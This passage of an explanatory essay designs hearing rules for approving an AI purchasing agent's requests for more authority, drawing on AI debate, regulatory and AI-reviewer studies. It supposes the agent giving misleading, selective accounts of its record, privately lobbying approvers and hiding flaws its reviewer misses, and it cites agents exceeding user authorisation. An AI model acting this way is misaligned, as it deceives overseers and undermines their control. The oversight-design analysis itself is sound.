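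The groups with the most effective type of counter-advocate also rated their own performance lowest. An organisation that chooses its counter-advocate by asking approvers which one they liked might reject the one that helped most.

Later experiments used better models but gave them a broader job. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, acting as a discussion leader, got groups to share more information but did not significantly improve their decisions. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success with GPT-5 in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Their 138 groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates, and each member had some information that the others lacked. The model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had access only to the candidate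 ratings that people mentioned in the chat.

The share of groups that chose the best candidate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 percent. Córdova and colleagues did not test the devil's advocate messages separately, so the summaries or prompts may have caused the improvement. They also counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping people agree rather than from challenging their views.

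Seniority can influence a group's decision more than an objection does. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put one junior member and three senior ones in each of 24 groups. They designed the tasks so that the seniors would prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. The juniors were more satisfied with the outcome when an AI raised counterarguments, but across the experiment the decision matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so the seniors' preference was not necessarily wrong.

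In another version, juniors could send their objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Lee and colleagues expected this to make the juniors feel safer, but they felt less safe than with no AI. Some seniors had dismissed the messages because they came from an AI. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." If a purchasing manager is afraid to criticise the agent openly and reports the late deliveries through the rival AI, the report might be ignored too.

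None of these experiments tested the opposite arrangement, in which a person presents flaws that an AI has found. The hospital's rival AI could read all 240 drafts and flag the suspicious ones. A purchasing manager could then check those, throw out the false alarms and take the rest to the finance director, who could question a colleague who has looked at the orders.

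## What hearing rules help a weaker opponent?

The most useful rules probably give the opponent the agent's records, limit how much each side can write, and make the approver deal with every serious objection. Researchers have tried only a few such rules with AI systems. The evidence for the rest comes mainly from courts and from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where the party seeking a decision often knows more than the official who makes it.

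At the hospital group, a hearing on the purchasing agent's request could have seven steps, plus a ban on private contact throughout.

| Step | Rule | Weakness it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written request | Claims that someone can check | Vague claims | Weak evidence from AI debates |
| Disclosure | The full log and every failed test | Selective facts | Inferred from drug trials and criminal courts |
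| Testing | Fixed period, no approval by default | An opponent who needs more time | Inferred from drug approvals |
| Opposing case | Equal limits on length and speed | An opponent who writes less | Tested with AI, one speaker at a time |
| Reply | Both sides reply at once | An advantage from speaking order | Order tested with AI, with conflicting results |
| Decision | Burden of proof on the agent, written answers to objections | An approver who leans towards approval | Inferred from courts and government agencies |
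| Expiry | The grant ends unless someone renews it | Mistakes that last | Inferred |
| Throughout | No private contact with approvers | Claims the opponent never hears | Inferred |

### The written request

The hearing starts with a form on which the agent states exactly what it wants. The hospital could adapt the statement of access that Tsipursky proposes in FedScoop, which also covers an AI system's credentials and whether it can run code or contact outsiders. Instead of "the right to change suppliers," the agent might request permission to edit the supplier database and to sign contracts of up to a year. The counter-advocate could then oppose only the permission to sign contracts.

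The agent's supporting claims should be just as specific. The log shows that "managers accepted at least 90 percent of drafts above $100,000 unchanged" is false, but "the agent handles large orders well" is too vague to check.

The hospital should also choose the measures before the agent's trial period begins. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* follows 105 trials of antidepressants, including 52 that the FDA judged negative or questionable. Journal articles presented ten of those 52 as successes by omitting unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome with a secondary one. An agent that picked its measures afterwards could likewise report that it bought cheaper gloves but leave out late deliveries.

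Some evidence suggests that concrete facts help people judge AI debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), two AIs accused different suspects in each of four detective stories. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. Among those who explained their choice, 77 percent of the people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 46 percent of the others. Those who relied on physical evidence may just have been more careful readers, or the physical clues may have been plainer in some stories.

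A form can still require the wrong facts, since the agent's 96 percent acceptance rate would pass any check despite being misleading. The counter-advocate should therefore be able to add questions to the form, such as "How many of the largest drafts did managers change?" A blank answer to one of these questions would also give the director a new reason to be suspicious.

### Disclosure of logs and failed tests

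The counter-advocate needs the whole order log, the agent's earlier requests, its messages to suppliers and the results of every test, including the failed ones. The agent should also have to list the results that count most against its request. Access to the records is enough for an opponent who knows where to look, but the list helps one who would not have thought to sort the drafts by size.

Drug trials show how much people can miss without such a rule. A company seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its later-stage trials, but for a long time it could largely choose which to publish. The FDA judged 53 of the 105 antidepressant trials positive, or about half. Journals published 52 of those but only 25 of the other 52, including ten that were made to look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 77 trials, 62 of which (81 percent) looked positive.

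Disclosure rules seem to reduce this problem without ending it. From 2005, new policies required companies to register trials and later to report the results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared antidepressants approved before and after these changes. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11 to 47 percent. Journals exaggerated the average benefit by 0.10 standard deviations for the older drugs and by 0.05 for the newer ones. The newer group contained only 15 negative trials, and other things changed over the same years, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement.

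A duty to disclose evidence is weakest when the party that owes it also controls the file. American prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence in the defendant's favour. The National Registry of Exonerations' *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (2021) examined 2,400 cases in which courts or officials had cleared a convicted person because of new evidence of innocence. Officials had concealed favourable evidence in 44 percent of them, and few were disciplined for misconduct. The report does not measure how common misconduct is in all criminal cases, as the ABA Journal points out.

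The hospital should therefore send the log to the counter-advocate straight from the purchasing system, without letting the agent select or edit it. The agent's own list of adverse results would supplement the log, never replace it. The hospital can't discipline an agent as it would an employee, but it can cancel any grant the agent obtained by withholding a bad result.

### Time for testing

A slower opponent needs time with the records and a copy of the system before it writes anything. Six weeks might be enough for a red team to send fake quotes and for a purchasing manager to call the suppliers that delivered late. The hospital would have to keep the same version of the agent throughout, or the tests would apply to a system it no longer uses.

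The FDA's experience suggests that giving the approver a deadline is risky. A 1992 law introduced deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and Congress later shortened the standard one from 12 months to 10. According to the Harvard News Office (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that approvals then bunched in the two months before the deadline. He also reported that those drugs went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved after the deadline, although FDA staff disputed this. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* summarises a later study that found similar surges in approvals around the world at the end of each month and year, even though no specific policy required them.

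If the finance director runs out of time, the agent's limit should stay at $10,000. Otherwise an agent could improve its chances by submitting its request in the last week of the financial year. But refusing by default gives the counter-advocate a reason to stall, so the counter-advocate needs a firm deadline even if the director doesn't have one.

### Equal limits on the two cases

Limits on length and speed are the best-tested way to help a weaker speaker. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, they removed the AI's entire lead over coached debaters, though the AI and the debaters did not argue directly against each other. A hearing might give each side 1,000 words for its case and 500 for its reply.

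Length limits could hurt an opponent whose best objection needs a long explanation, so log pages and test records should not count towards them. But each page or record should support a specific claim in the text. Otherwise, the agent could attach 400 pages of favourable material to a 1,000-word case.

Holding both sides to equal length doesn't prevent persuasive wording either. Liu and colleagues' AI debaters sometimes used jargon, faulty reasoning, extra detail or repeated appeals to the opening facts. Together, these techniques moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right, but none of the four had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect.

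Warning the director about rhetorical tricks probably wouldn't help much. Only 30 percent of people who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the side that used the technique, and about half of those who read an unaltered debate thought they noticed bias. A clerk could put both cases into the same format, with one claim and its evidence per line, but nobody seems to have tested this format on AI debates.

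### Should the opponent speak last?

Giving the weaker side the last word may hurt it when the judges are people. Liu and colleagues found that human judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second, so about three in five chose the first speaker whether or not it was telling the truth. By contrast, an AI judge tended to favour the second speaker when AIs debated moral questions.

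This result is less certain than it looks because the researchers fixed the speaking order within each story. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the stories in which it spoke first were easier to solve, that alone could explain the difference. The evidence doesn't establish which order is better for a counter-advocate, and the answer may depend on whether a person or an AI is deciding.

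A safer rule gives neither side the advantage. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time, after reading only the earlier rounds, and then swapped the order in which the arguments appeared. The hospital could set one deadline for both opening cases and another for both replies. If the agent introduces a new fact in its reply, the counter-advocate should get a chance to answer it. Liu and colleagues went further and banned new evidence from the last round.

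### A burden of proof on the requester

If the agent bears the burden of proof, the director refuses the expansion unless the agent has shown that it is safe enough. The counter-advocate then only has to show that eight large drafts, five of which managers changed, are too little evidence that a $500,000 limit is safe. It doesn't have to prove that the limit is dangerous.

The director also needs to know how sure she must be. Let *C* be the cost of granting an unsafe request and *B* the cost of refusing a safe one. If *p* is the chance that the request is safe, granting it is better when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means that

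*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If wrongly granting the request would do nine times as much harm as wrongly refusing it, the person deciding needs to be more than 90 percent sure that granting it is right. The hospital should agree on this threshold before the agent makes its case.

The hearing rules should also state the standard of proof as a number. In 1985, the psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors civil cases with different standards of proof. Stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for the plaintiff when stated as percentages, but not when stated in the usual legal wording.

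People can reverse the burden of proof without noticing. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had ended up having to prove the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove it was safe. They couldn't, their managers approved the launch, and all seven crew members died. A finance director makes the same mistake if she asks the counter-advocate, "Can you show that this will go wrong?"

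### Three ways to decide

The burden of proof does not settle how the director must handle each objection. An objection is *material* if it could change the decision if correct. The objection about late deliveries is material, but one about spelling mistakes in the agent's notes is not.

| Decision rule | How a weak opponent can succeed | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| The approver weighs everything freely | By persuading her | She ignores the objection and never says why |
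| She answers each material objection in writing | By raising a point that is hard to answer on paper | She decides first and finds reasons later |
| She refuses while a material objection stands unanswered | By raising a point that nobody can answer | The opponent raises endless objections |

Letting the approver weigh the arguments freely is simple, but a weak opponent must then rely on persuasion and the approver's goodwill. For example, President Johnson heard George Ball's objections to the Vietnam War but never had to answer them.

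### Answering objections in writing

Writing reasons can reduce bias if decision-makers write them themselves before deciding. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) gave serving Chinese judges a case and material meant to make them dislike the defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected than those who decided at once. Making judges pause to think had a similar effect, but delegating the writing reinforced the bias. The finance director should therefore write her answers before she decides, without letting the agent or an AI assistant draft them.

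Written reasons may do less when the approver has already taken a side. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, ran survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. Giving reasons hardly reduced people's tendency to favour a policy because their own party had proposed it. Estimating costs and benefits reduced it, apparently even when people did the analysis badly, but some bias remained. It might therefore help if a director who championed the agent last year had to estimate the cost of a late delivery as well as explain her decision.

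The reasons given for a decision can also be excuses. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges influenced by something irrelevant could justify the result with a range of legal techniques. A written answer would still help the hospital because someone can compare it with the log later. If the director writes that a port strike caused the late deliveries, an auditor can check whether there was one.

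These rules take time to follow. American agencies have to explain new regulations well enough to survive a challenge in court, so they have compiled longer and longer records. According to Chen and Libgober, researchers disagree about whether this has seriously slowed regulation. A single purchasing request should need a record of only a few pages.

### Refusing until someone answers

The third rule gives a weak opponent the most protection because the opponent doesn't have to argue well to use it. If the counter-advocate points out that two of six new suppliers delivered late, the request can't proceed until someone explains the delays or shows that they don't matter. The agent could also drop its request to choose suppliers and ask only for the higher limit.

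An opponent can abuse this rule by always raising another objection. Something similar happened with the FDA's *citizen petitions*, which anyone can file to raise concerns about a drug awaiting approval. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* reports that the agency had to address the merits of every petition, and that brand-name drug makers filed most of the petitions against cheaper generic copies. ViroPharma sent 24 petitions and 22 other filings about a single drug. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, alleged that this delayed generic competition and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Bayer filed a petition one day before its patent expired.

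Congress tried to limit the abuse in 2007. The FDA may no longer delay an approval because of such a petition unless public health requires it, and it must now reply within 150 days. According to the FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, the agency approved 802 applications of the relevant kinds in the year to September 2022, and petitions delayed none of them. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* criticises the agency for not counting a delay if it answers within the deadline. The FDA also says it met the deadlines partly by taking staff away from other work, including other petitions.

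Ignoring such objections altogether would also have been a mistake. Of the 262 petitions resolved since 2008, the agency granted 4 percent in full and 22 percent in part.

The law let the FDA quickly dismiss a petition if its main purpose was delay and it raised no valid issue on its face. For years the agency never used this power, because it was too hard to prove a company's purpose from a document full of safety concerns. A test of motive would be useless at the hospital anyway, since the counter-advocate's job is to oppose the request.

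Limits on number and timing are easier to enforce. Suppose the director wrongly treats an answered objection as unanswered 5 percent of the time. If her mistakes are independent, a sound request survives five objections 77 percent of the time, but fifty objections 8 percent of the time. A rival AI can write fifty objections in a minute. The hospital might therefore allow five, each with supporting evidence, and accept later ones only if they rest on facts the counter-advocate could not have known before. But with a limit of five, a counter-advocate who judges objections poorly may leave out the best one.

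The director must decide whether an answer is good enough, because the counter-advocate would have a veto if it made that decision. For most requests, requiring written answers is probably the better rule, because it creates a record without letting one mistaken objection block a sound request. Refusing a request until someone answers the objection makes more sense for powers the hospital could not easily take back, such as signing a five-year contract.

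### Several approvers and private contact

Three approvers who judge separately can catch one another's mistakes. If each has a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe request, and their errors are independent, a majority will approve it 22 percent of the time. If all three must agree, the chance falls below 3 percent, but they would also refuse more safe requests.

Approvers should record their votes before they talk. Carro and colleagues' human judges got their best results when they voted separately. When copies of the same AI model deliberated as judges, correct judges in the minority gave up their answer more often than wrong ones corrected theirs, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. If the hospital uses AI approvers, it should choose different models or keep them from conferring.

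Private conversations with the agent would undo much of this. If it could speak to each of the three approvers alone and raise each one's chance of wrongly approving from 30 to 50 percent, the majority would be wrong half the time. It could also promise the finance director lower stocks and the head nurse bigger reserves without either noticing the contradiction.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used private text chats, but they did not compare private with public persuasion, so the benefit of banning private chats is an inference.

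American law bans private lobbying in formal, trial-like agency hearings. An official who receives a private message about the merits must put it on the public record, and the party who sent it can lose the case. Courts have sometimes gone further. In 1959, a federal appeals court overturned a decision to move a television channel to St Louis because the head of a company that wanted it had privately lobbied the commissioners, to whom he had also sent turkeys for Christmas.

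The purchasing agent talks to finance staff every day, so the hospital can't ban all contact. It could bar the agent from discussing the request in routine messages, and keep every question from an approver and every answer in a file that the counter-advocate can read. The same rules need to cover an AI assistant that summarises the case for the director, because the agent could otherwise influence her through it.

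### When the grant expires

Even a good hearing will sometimes approve the wrong request, so the grant should end on a set date unless the director renews it. The agent would have the burden of proof again at renewal. Tsipursky recommends short-lived credentials for agents that act within tight limits. With these, the hospital's purchasing system could restore the $10,000 limit automatically when the grant ends.

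Some events should end the grant early, such as a new version of the underlying model or a second shortage from a new supplier. The *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* brief suggests a second review for some drugs approved in busy periods. Similarly, a limit approved in the year-end rush could expire after one month instead of six.

An expiry date alone may come before there is enough evidence to judge the agent, which drafted only eight orders above $100,000 in its first six months. If a safe agent handles 95 percent of such orders properly and an unsafe one handles 80 percent, and the orders are independent, the safe agent has a 66 percent chance of handling all eight properly and the unsafe one has a 17 percent chance. So eight good orders would multiply the odds that the agent is safe by about four. The hospital might do better to set the expiry at, say, twenty large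 orders, with a final date in case the agent never drafts that many.

Renewal can easily become a formality. After a year of automatic ordering, the managers who used to choose suppliers may have moved to other work, so the hospital would have to hire people if it refused to renew the agent's authority. The hospital can keep refusal practical by having managers handle one large order in five themselves. The next counter-advocate could also compare the agent's orders with theirs.

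## When is an opponent who always says no worth its cost?

An opponent who always says no is worth its cost if the harm it prevents by stopping bad requests outweighs the benefit lost by blocking good ones plus the expense of its work. An organisation can estimate part of this by planting requests with known flaws among sound ones. Nobody seems to have run such a trial on requests to give an AI more authority. The nearest evidence comes from people and AI models that reviewed code, scientific papers or single commands.

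### What an automatic objection tells the approver

The counter-advocate objects to every request, so only the content of its objection, and not the fact that it objected, can change the finance director's odds that the expansion is safe.

A reviewer who nearly always objects is almost as uninformative as one who always does. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) showed 12 AI models 228 computer circuit designs written in code, one at a time. Half had a known bug. GPT-4.1 rejected 98 percent of the faulty designs but also 59 percent of the correct ones, so only 63 percent of the designs it rejected were faulty. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 96 percent of the faulty designs but only 2 percent of the correct ones, so 98 percent of the designs it rejected were faulty.

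A correct rejection can rest on a false reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74 percent of the faulty designs but identified the bug in only 41 percent of them. The hospital group should therefore credit its counter-advocate with catching a flaw only when it names the right one.

Choosing a verdict before giving reasons may lead to bad reasons. Three of the models became 8 points more accurate on average when they wrote their reasons before their verdict. Telling them to trace the logic did not help if they still gave the verdict first. A counter-advocate always starts with its verdict, because it is assigned to argue for refusal. A rival AI might do better if the hospital first asked it to list everything it found in the order log, and then to write the case for refusal.

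### Why argue only against expansion?

If the director refuses the request, the agent can ask again in six months. If she lets it sign five-year contracts, she can withdraw the permission later, but the contracts will still bind the hospitals. This difference is the main argument for an opponent who argues only against expansion.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) made the general argument about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. If development would permanently destroy a landscape whose value may become clearer later, a decision-maker should be more reluctant to develop than the expected costs and benefits alone would suggest. The OECD defines the *quasi-option value* of waiting as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

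Suppose that if the agent gets the right to sign contracts, the hospitals will gain $1 million over five years if it chooses suppliers well and lose $3 million if it chooses badly. The director thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it will choose well. Granting the right today is worth $200,000 on average (0.8 × $1 million − 0.2 × $3 million), so it looks like a good decision.

But suppose a six-month trial, with managers still signing the contracts, would show whether the agent chooses well. The director could then turn down a bad agent, and with a good one she would lose only the first six months' gain of $100,000. Waiting is worth $720,000 on average (0.8 × $900,000).

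| Situation | Grant now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts bind for five years, and the trial shows whether the agent chooses well | $200,000 | $720,000 |
| The same trial, but the hospitals can cancel everything after six months | $740,000 | $720,000 |
| Contracts bind for five years, and waiting teaches nothing | $200,000 | $180,000 |

Waiting is better only when the grant of authority is hard to reverse and the director learns something during the delay. The argument for waiting is much weaker for a spending limit that she can restore in a minute.

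An organization may also learn very little from a bare refusal. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI. In the model, a company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about using AI in its own operations, while a company that pays for a limited pilot learns and can still decline. A counter-advocate who proposes a trial therefore has a better argument than one who only says no.

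### The harm that delay can do

The opposing argument is that a refusal can be just as irreversible. The OECD points out that the benefits lost by not acting, like the costs of acting, may be impossible to recover. If a glove supplier fails while the agent waits for a manager's signature, the hospitals may have to postpone operations, and giving the agent more authority six months later won't help those patients.

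Organisations may also wait too long because each hopes to learn from the others. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes this problem for irreversible decisions in general. Whoever acts first bears the risk alone, while everyone else learns from the result. For example, ten hospital groups could each refuse to give their AI agents more authority until another group has tried it.

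*Status quo bias*, a preference for the present arrangement just because it is the present one, would make this worse. If the director already has this bias, an opponent who always argues for refusal pushes her further in the wrong direction. Some hearing rules also favour refusal, such as a burden of proof on the agent and a limit that stays at $10,000 if time runs out. An organisation that adds a permanent opponent to these two rules may be correcting for the same risk three times.

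People who review small AI requests seem to approve nearly all of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of its programming agent's requests to run individual commands. Most of those commands are probably safe, so a high rate is partly justified. The same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, although some of those users presumably just want changes. A request for a $500,000 limit is more like a plan than a single command, so the hospital shouldn't assume that its director is too lenient.

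### A test of whether the role pays

The two arguments are partly about quantities, and an organisation can put them into one inequality. Let *p* be the share of requests that are bad, *s* the share of those that the opponent stops, and *L* the loss from a bad grant. Let *f* be the share of good requests that the opponent blocks, and *G* the gain from a good grant. On an average request, the opponent prevents a loss of *p* × *s* × *L* and gives up a gain of (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*. Before running costs, the role pays if

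*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*.

Suppose 5 percent of requests are bad, and the opponent stops 40 percent of the bad ones and 10 percent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it stops 20 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones. If granting a bad request does harm *L* and granting a good one does good *G*, the opponent is worth having only if 20 × *L* is greater than 95 × *G*, so *L* must be more than 4.75 times *G*.

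| Bad requests (*p*) | Bad ones stopped (*s*) | Good ones blocked (*f*) | The role pays if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 40 percent | 10 percent | 4.75 × *G* |
| 5 percent | 80 percent | 10 percent | 2.4 × *G* |
| 5 percent | 40 percent | 2 percent | 0.95 × *G* |
| 1 percent | 40 percent | 10 percent | 24.75 × *G* |
| 20 percent | 40 percent | 10 percent | 1 × *G* |

When bad requests are rare, the result depends mostly on false alarms. Halving false alarms helps exactly as much as doubling the number of bad requests stopped, and may be easier to do, for example by requiring evidence for each objection.

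*G* is smaller when a refusal only delays a good grant. If the grant is worth $40,000 over two years, a six-month delay costs $10,000. In the first row of the table, the role would then be worth its cost if a bad grant cost more than $47,500, compared with $190,000 if the refusal were permanent.

The opponent's own work also costs money. If *G* is $10,000 and *L* is $100,000, the first row gives an average benefit of $1,050 per request ($2,000 in prevented losses minus $950 in lost gains). That might pay for two days of a purchasing manager's time, but not for a six-week test by a red team. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) lists delay and staff time among the known drawbacks of deciding by committee.

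Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, derived a similar condition for requiring a second reviewer's approval. If each reviewer independently approves 90 percent of good projects and 50 percent of bad ones, adding the second blocks another 9 percent of good projects (0.9 × 0.1) and another 25 percent of bad ones (0.5 × 0.5). They found that a second review is worth more when bad projects are common and when losses are large compared with gains.

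A counter-advocate cannot block a request, so *s* and *f* depend on what it finds and on how the director reacts. Both count only the decisions that its presence changes, and *s* can be negative because weak objections sometimes make approval more likely.

The inequality also treats *p* as fixed. Sah and Stiglitz note that the mix of projects people propose can depend on how likely each kind is to win approval. An agent that expects somebody to search the log might stop making its weakest requests. The counter-advocate would then have fewer bad requests to stop and would look less useful, even though it had deterred the missing ones.

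### Planting flawed requests

To measure *s* and *f*, the hospital could write 50 requests with known flaws and 50 sound ones, and give each request to two approvers. A coin toss would decide which of the two also hears the counter-advocate. Someone outside the hearing would know which requests are planted and make sure that none takes effect.

| Planted requests | Refused without an opponent | Refused with an opponent | Difference |
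|---|---|---|---|
| 50 flawed | 10 (20 percent) | 30 (60 percent) | *s* = 40 points |
| 50 sound | 5 (10 percent) | 10 (20 percent) | *f* = 10 points |

If a test included no sound requests, an opponent who persuaded the director to refuse everything would get a perfect score. A trial at the BMJ, a medical journal, had this limitation. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 of the journal's reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors planted in it. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine in the first paper. According to ASAPbio, trained reviewers found more errors at first, but six months later they no longer did. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Because every paper was flawed, the trial couldn't show whether training also made them reject good ones.

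Random assignment is practical even in ordinary work. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) gave students eight AI writing suggestions, some with planted flaws, and randomly chose which students had to justify each decision to accept or reject one.

Anthropic has come closest to testing approvers with planted requests for AI authority, though its study had no opponent. It hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Participants refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that reviewer, and the participants had no projects of their own at stake, but their low refusal rate suggests that an opponent might prevent many bad approvals. The rate also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after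 50 or more requests. Approvers may therefore seem more alert in a trial where half of the requests are bad than they would be if only one in twenty were.

#### Making good flaws

Any opponent looks useful if the flaws planted to test it are easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models found the first versions so easily that the test was worthless, and making better ones required deleting text as well as altering it. Deletion would also suit the hospital's test, because the purchasing agent's original request misled by leaving things out. One planted request could omit the late deliveries, for example, while the log still listed them.

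The flaws should also vary in severity. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best AI reviewers found 57 to 73 percent of the subtlest planted errors, while the weakest found fewer than 5 percent of even the blatant ones. An average across all errors would not show whether an opponent can find the subtle ones.

Somebody also has to check that each flaw is real. Mahmud found that six of the original 120 "buggy" designs worked and failed their tests only because of quirks in the test software. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the AI reviewers had seemed to miss. All 12 models rejected one supposedly correct design, which turned out not to match its specification.

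#### How many requests are enough?

Suppose the counter-advocate names the planted flaw in 20 of the 50 flawed requests, a catch rate of 40 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.136,

or about 14 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 26 to 54 percent. The margin for *s* is wider, at about 18 points in the table above, because *s* is the difference between two uncertain rates.

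The bigger problem is the estimate of *f*, which is 10 points and also has a margin of about 14, so the counter-advocate might block anywhere from none to 24 percent of good requests. At 24 percent, a bad grant would have to do more than 11 times as much harm as a good grant does good for the counter-advocate to be worth using. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 380 good requests in each group, which is more than one hospital group is likely to write. Several organisations could share a set of requests, provided the agents and their opponents never see it.

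The hospital can't use planted requests to estimate *p*, because it chooses how many of them are flawed. It has to estimate *p* from how past grants turned out, and it never learns what would have happened if it had granted the requests it refused.

### Signs that the role has become a ritual

An opponent can keep filing objections long after they have stopped affecting anything. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator on checking AI decisions, expects reviewers to be independent, to have a manageable caseload and to be able to influence senior decisions. It also expects a log of the decisions they override, with reasons. Those expectations suggest several warning signs for a counter-advocate:

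- Its objections to different requests are the same apart from the dates and amounts.
- Access records show that it hasn't opened the order log.
- It has more requests to oppose than anyone could investigate in the time.
- The director announces her decision before she answers the objections.
- No objection has ever led to a smaller limit, a shorter term or an extra condition.
- Its memos go to a committee that can't change the agent's permissions.
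- It can't say what evidence would weaken its case, which was also true of Team B's claim about Soviet submarine detection.
- Planted flaws get through without comment.

The approver can also reduce the process to a formality. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager trained to review every candidate's score from an AI tool. The manager studies the candidates the tool marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A director could treat objections the same way, reading closely only when she already has doubts about a request.

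The committee in the list matches an example in *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), in which an advisory panel raises awareness but its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment. According to the same review, an organisation may properly keep its system after hearing a challenge if it documents its reasons and can still revise the decision.

A long run of approvals is weak evidence that the opponent's review has become a ritual. If 5 percent of requests are bad and the opponent stops 40 percent of those, it stops an average of one bad request per fifty requests. The chance that it stops none in twenty requests is 67 percent, and twenty requests take ten years if the agent makes two a year. Deliberately planting flaws in some requests would show much sooner whether the opponent catches them.

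Requiring a minimum number of changed requests would not help, because an agent that wanted $500,000 could ask for $600,000 and let the counter-advocate get the amount reduced to $500,000.

### Planted flaws and hidden ones

An opponent that does well on planted flaws may do worse on real ones. Mahmud tested 12 AI models as reviewers on 42 circuit designs, using real bugs that AI models had made while writing the code and planted bugs created by changing one small part of a correct version. Together, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to catch because they often change one visible symbol, whereas real ones sit in code that a model generated to look right.

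*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports the same pattern in scientific papers. Every AI review system tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that an AI had inserted. Human raters thought 34 percent of a sample of the inserted text did not flow from one sentence to the next.

Figures for AI reviewers of agents' actions are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its automated reviewer missed 17 percent of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, compared with 5.7 percent of artificial attempts to leak data. There were only 52 real cases, and they involved a different kind of misbehaviour, so the gap may have little to do with whether the cases were real or artificial.

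None of these real mistakes was an attempt to get past a particular opponent. A requester that hides flaws in its request can choose the kinds its opponent usually misses. Suppose there are ten kinds of flaw, and the counter-advocate always catches four and never catches the other six. The catch rate is 40 percent if the hospital plants all ten equally often, but it falls to zero if the agent learns from past hearings which four to avoid. Against such an agent, the hospital needs to know the catch rate for the kind of flaw that is hardest to catch, because the average is of very little use.

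How hard planted flaws are to find also depends on who writes them. In *FLAWS* (2025), AI models generally had more trouble identifying errors that GPT-5 planted in scientific papers than errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro planted. A purchasing manager's planted flaws may therefore be a poor substitute for those of an agent that writes better than the manager.

OpenAI has a similar concern about the AI reviewer that rules on its coding agent's requests to act outside set limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. They warn that a model hiding its intent could still submit a request that looks harmless, or do damage without making a request.

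The hospital can make its test harder by having a red team study the counter-advocate's past objections and write new flaws for every trial that are designed to get around them. Practicing on these flaws may also help the counter-advocate catch unfamiliar ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated reviewer, and Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer. When tested on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed.

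If the red team's best flaws cut *s* from 40 to 10 percent, the opponent would be worth having only if a bad grant did at least 19 times as much harm as a good grant does good, up from 4.75 times. The hospital might still keep the role for five-year contracts, where the possible loss is large and hard to reverse, and drop it for small increases in the spending limit.
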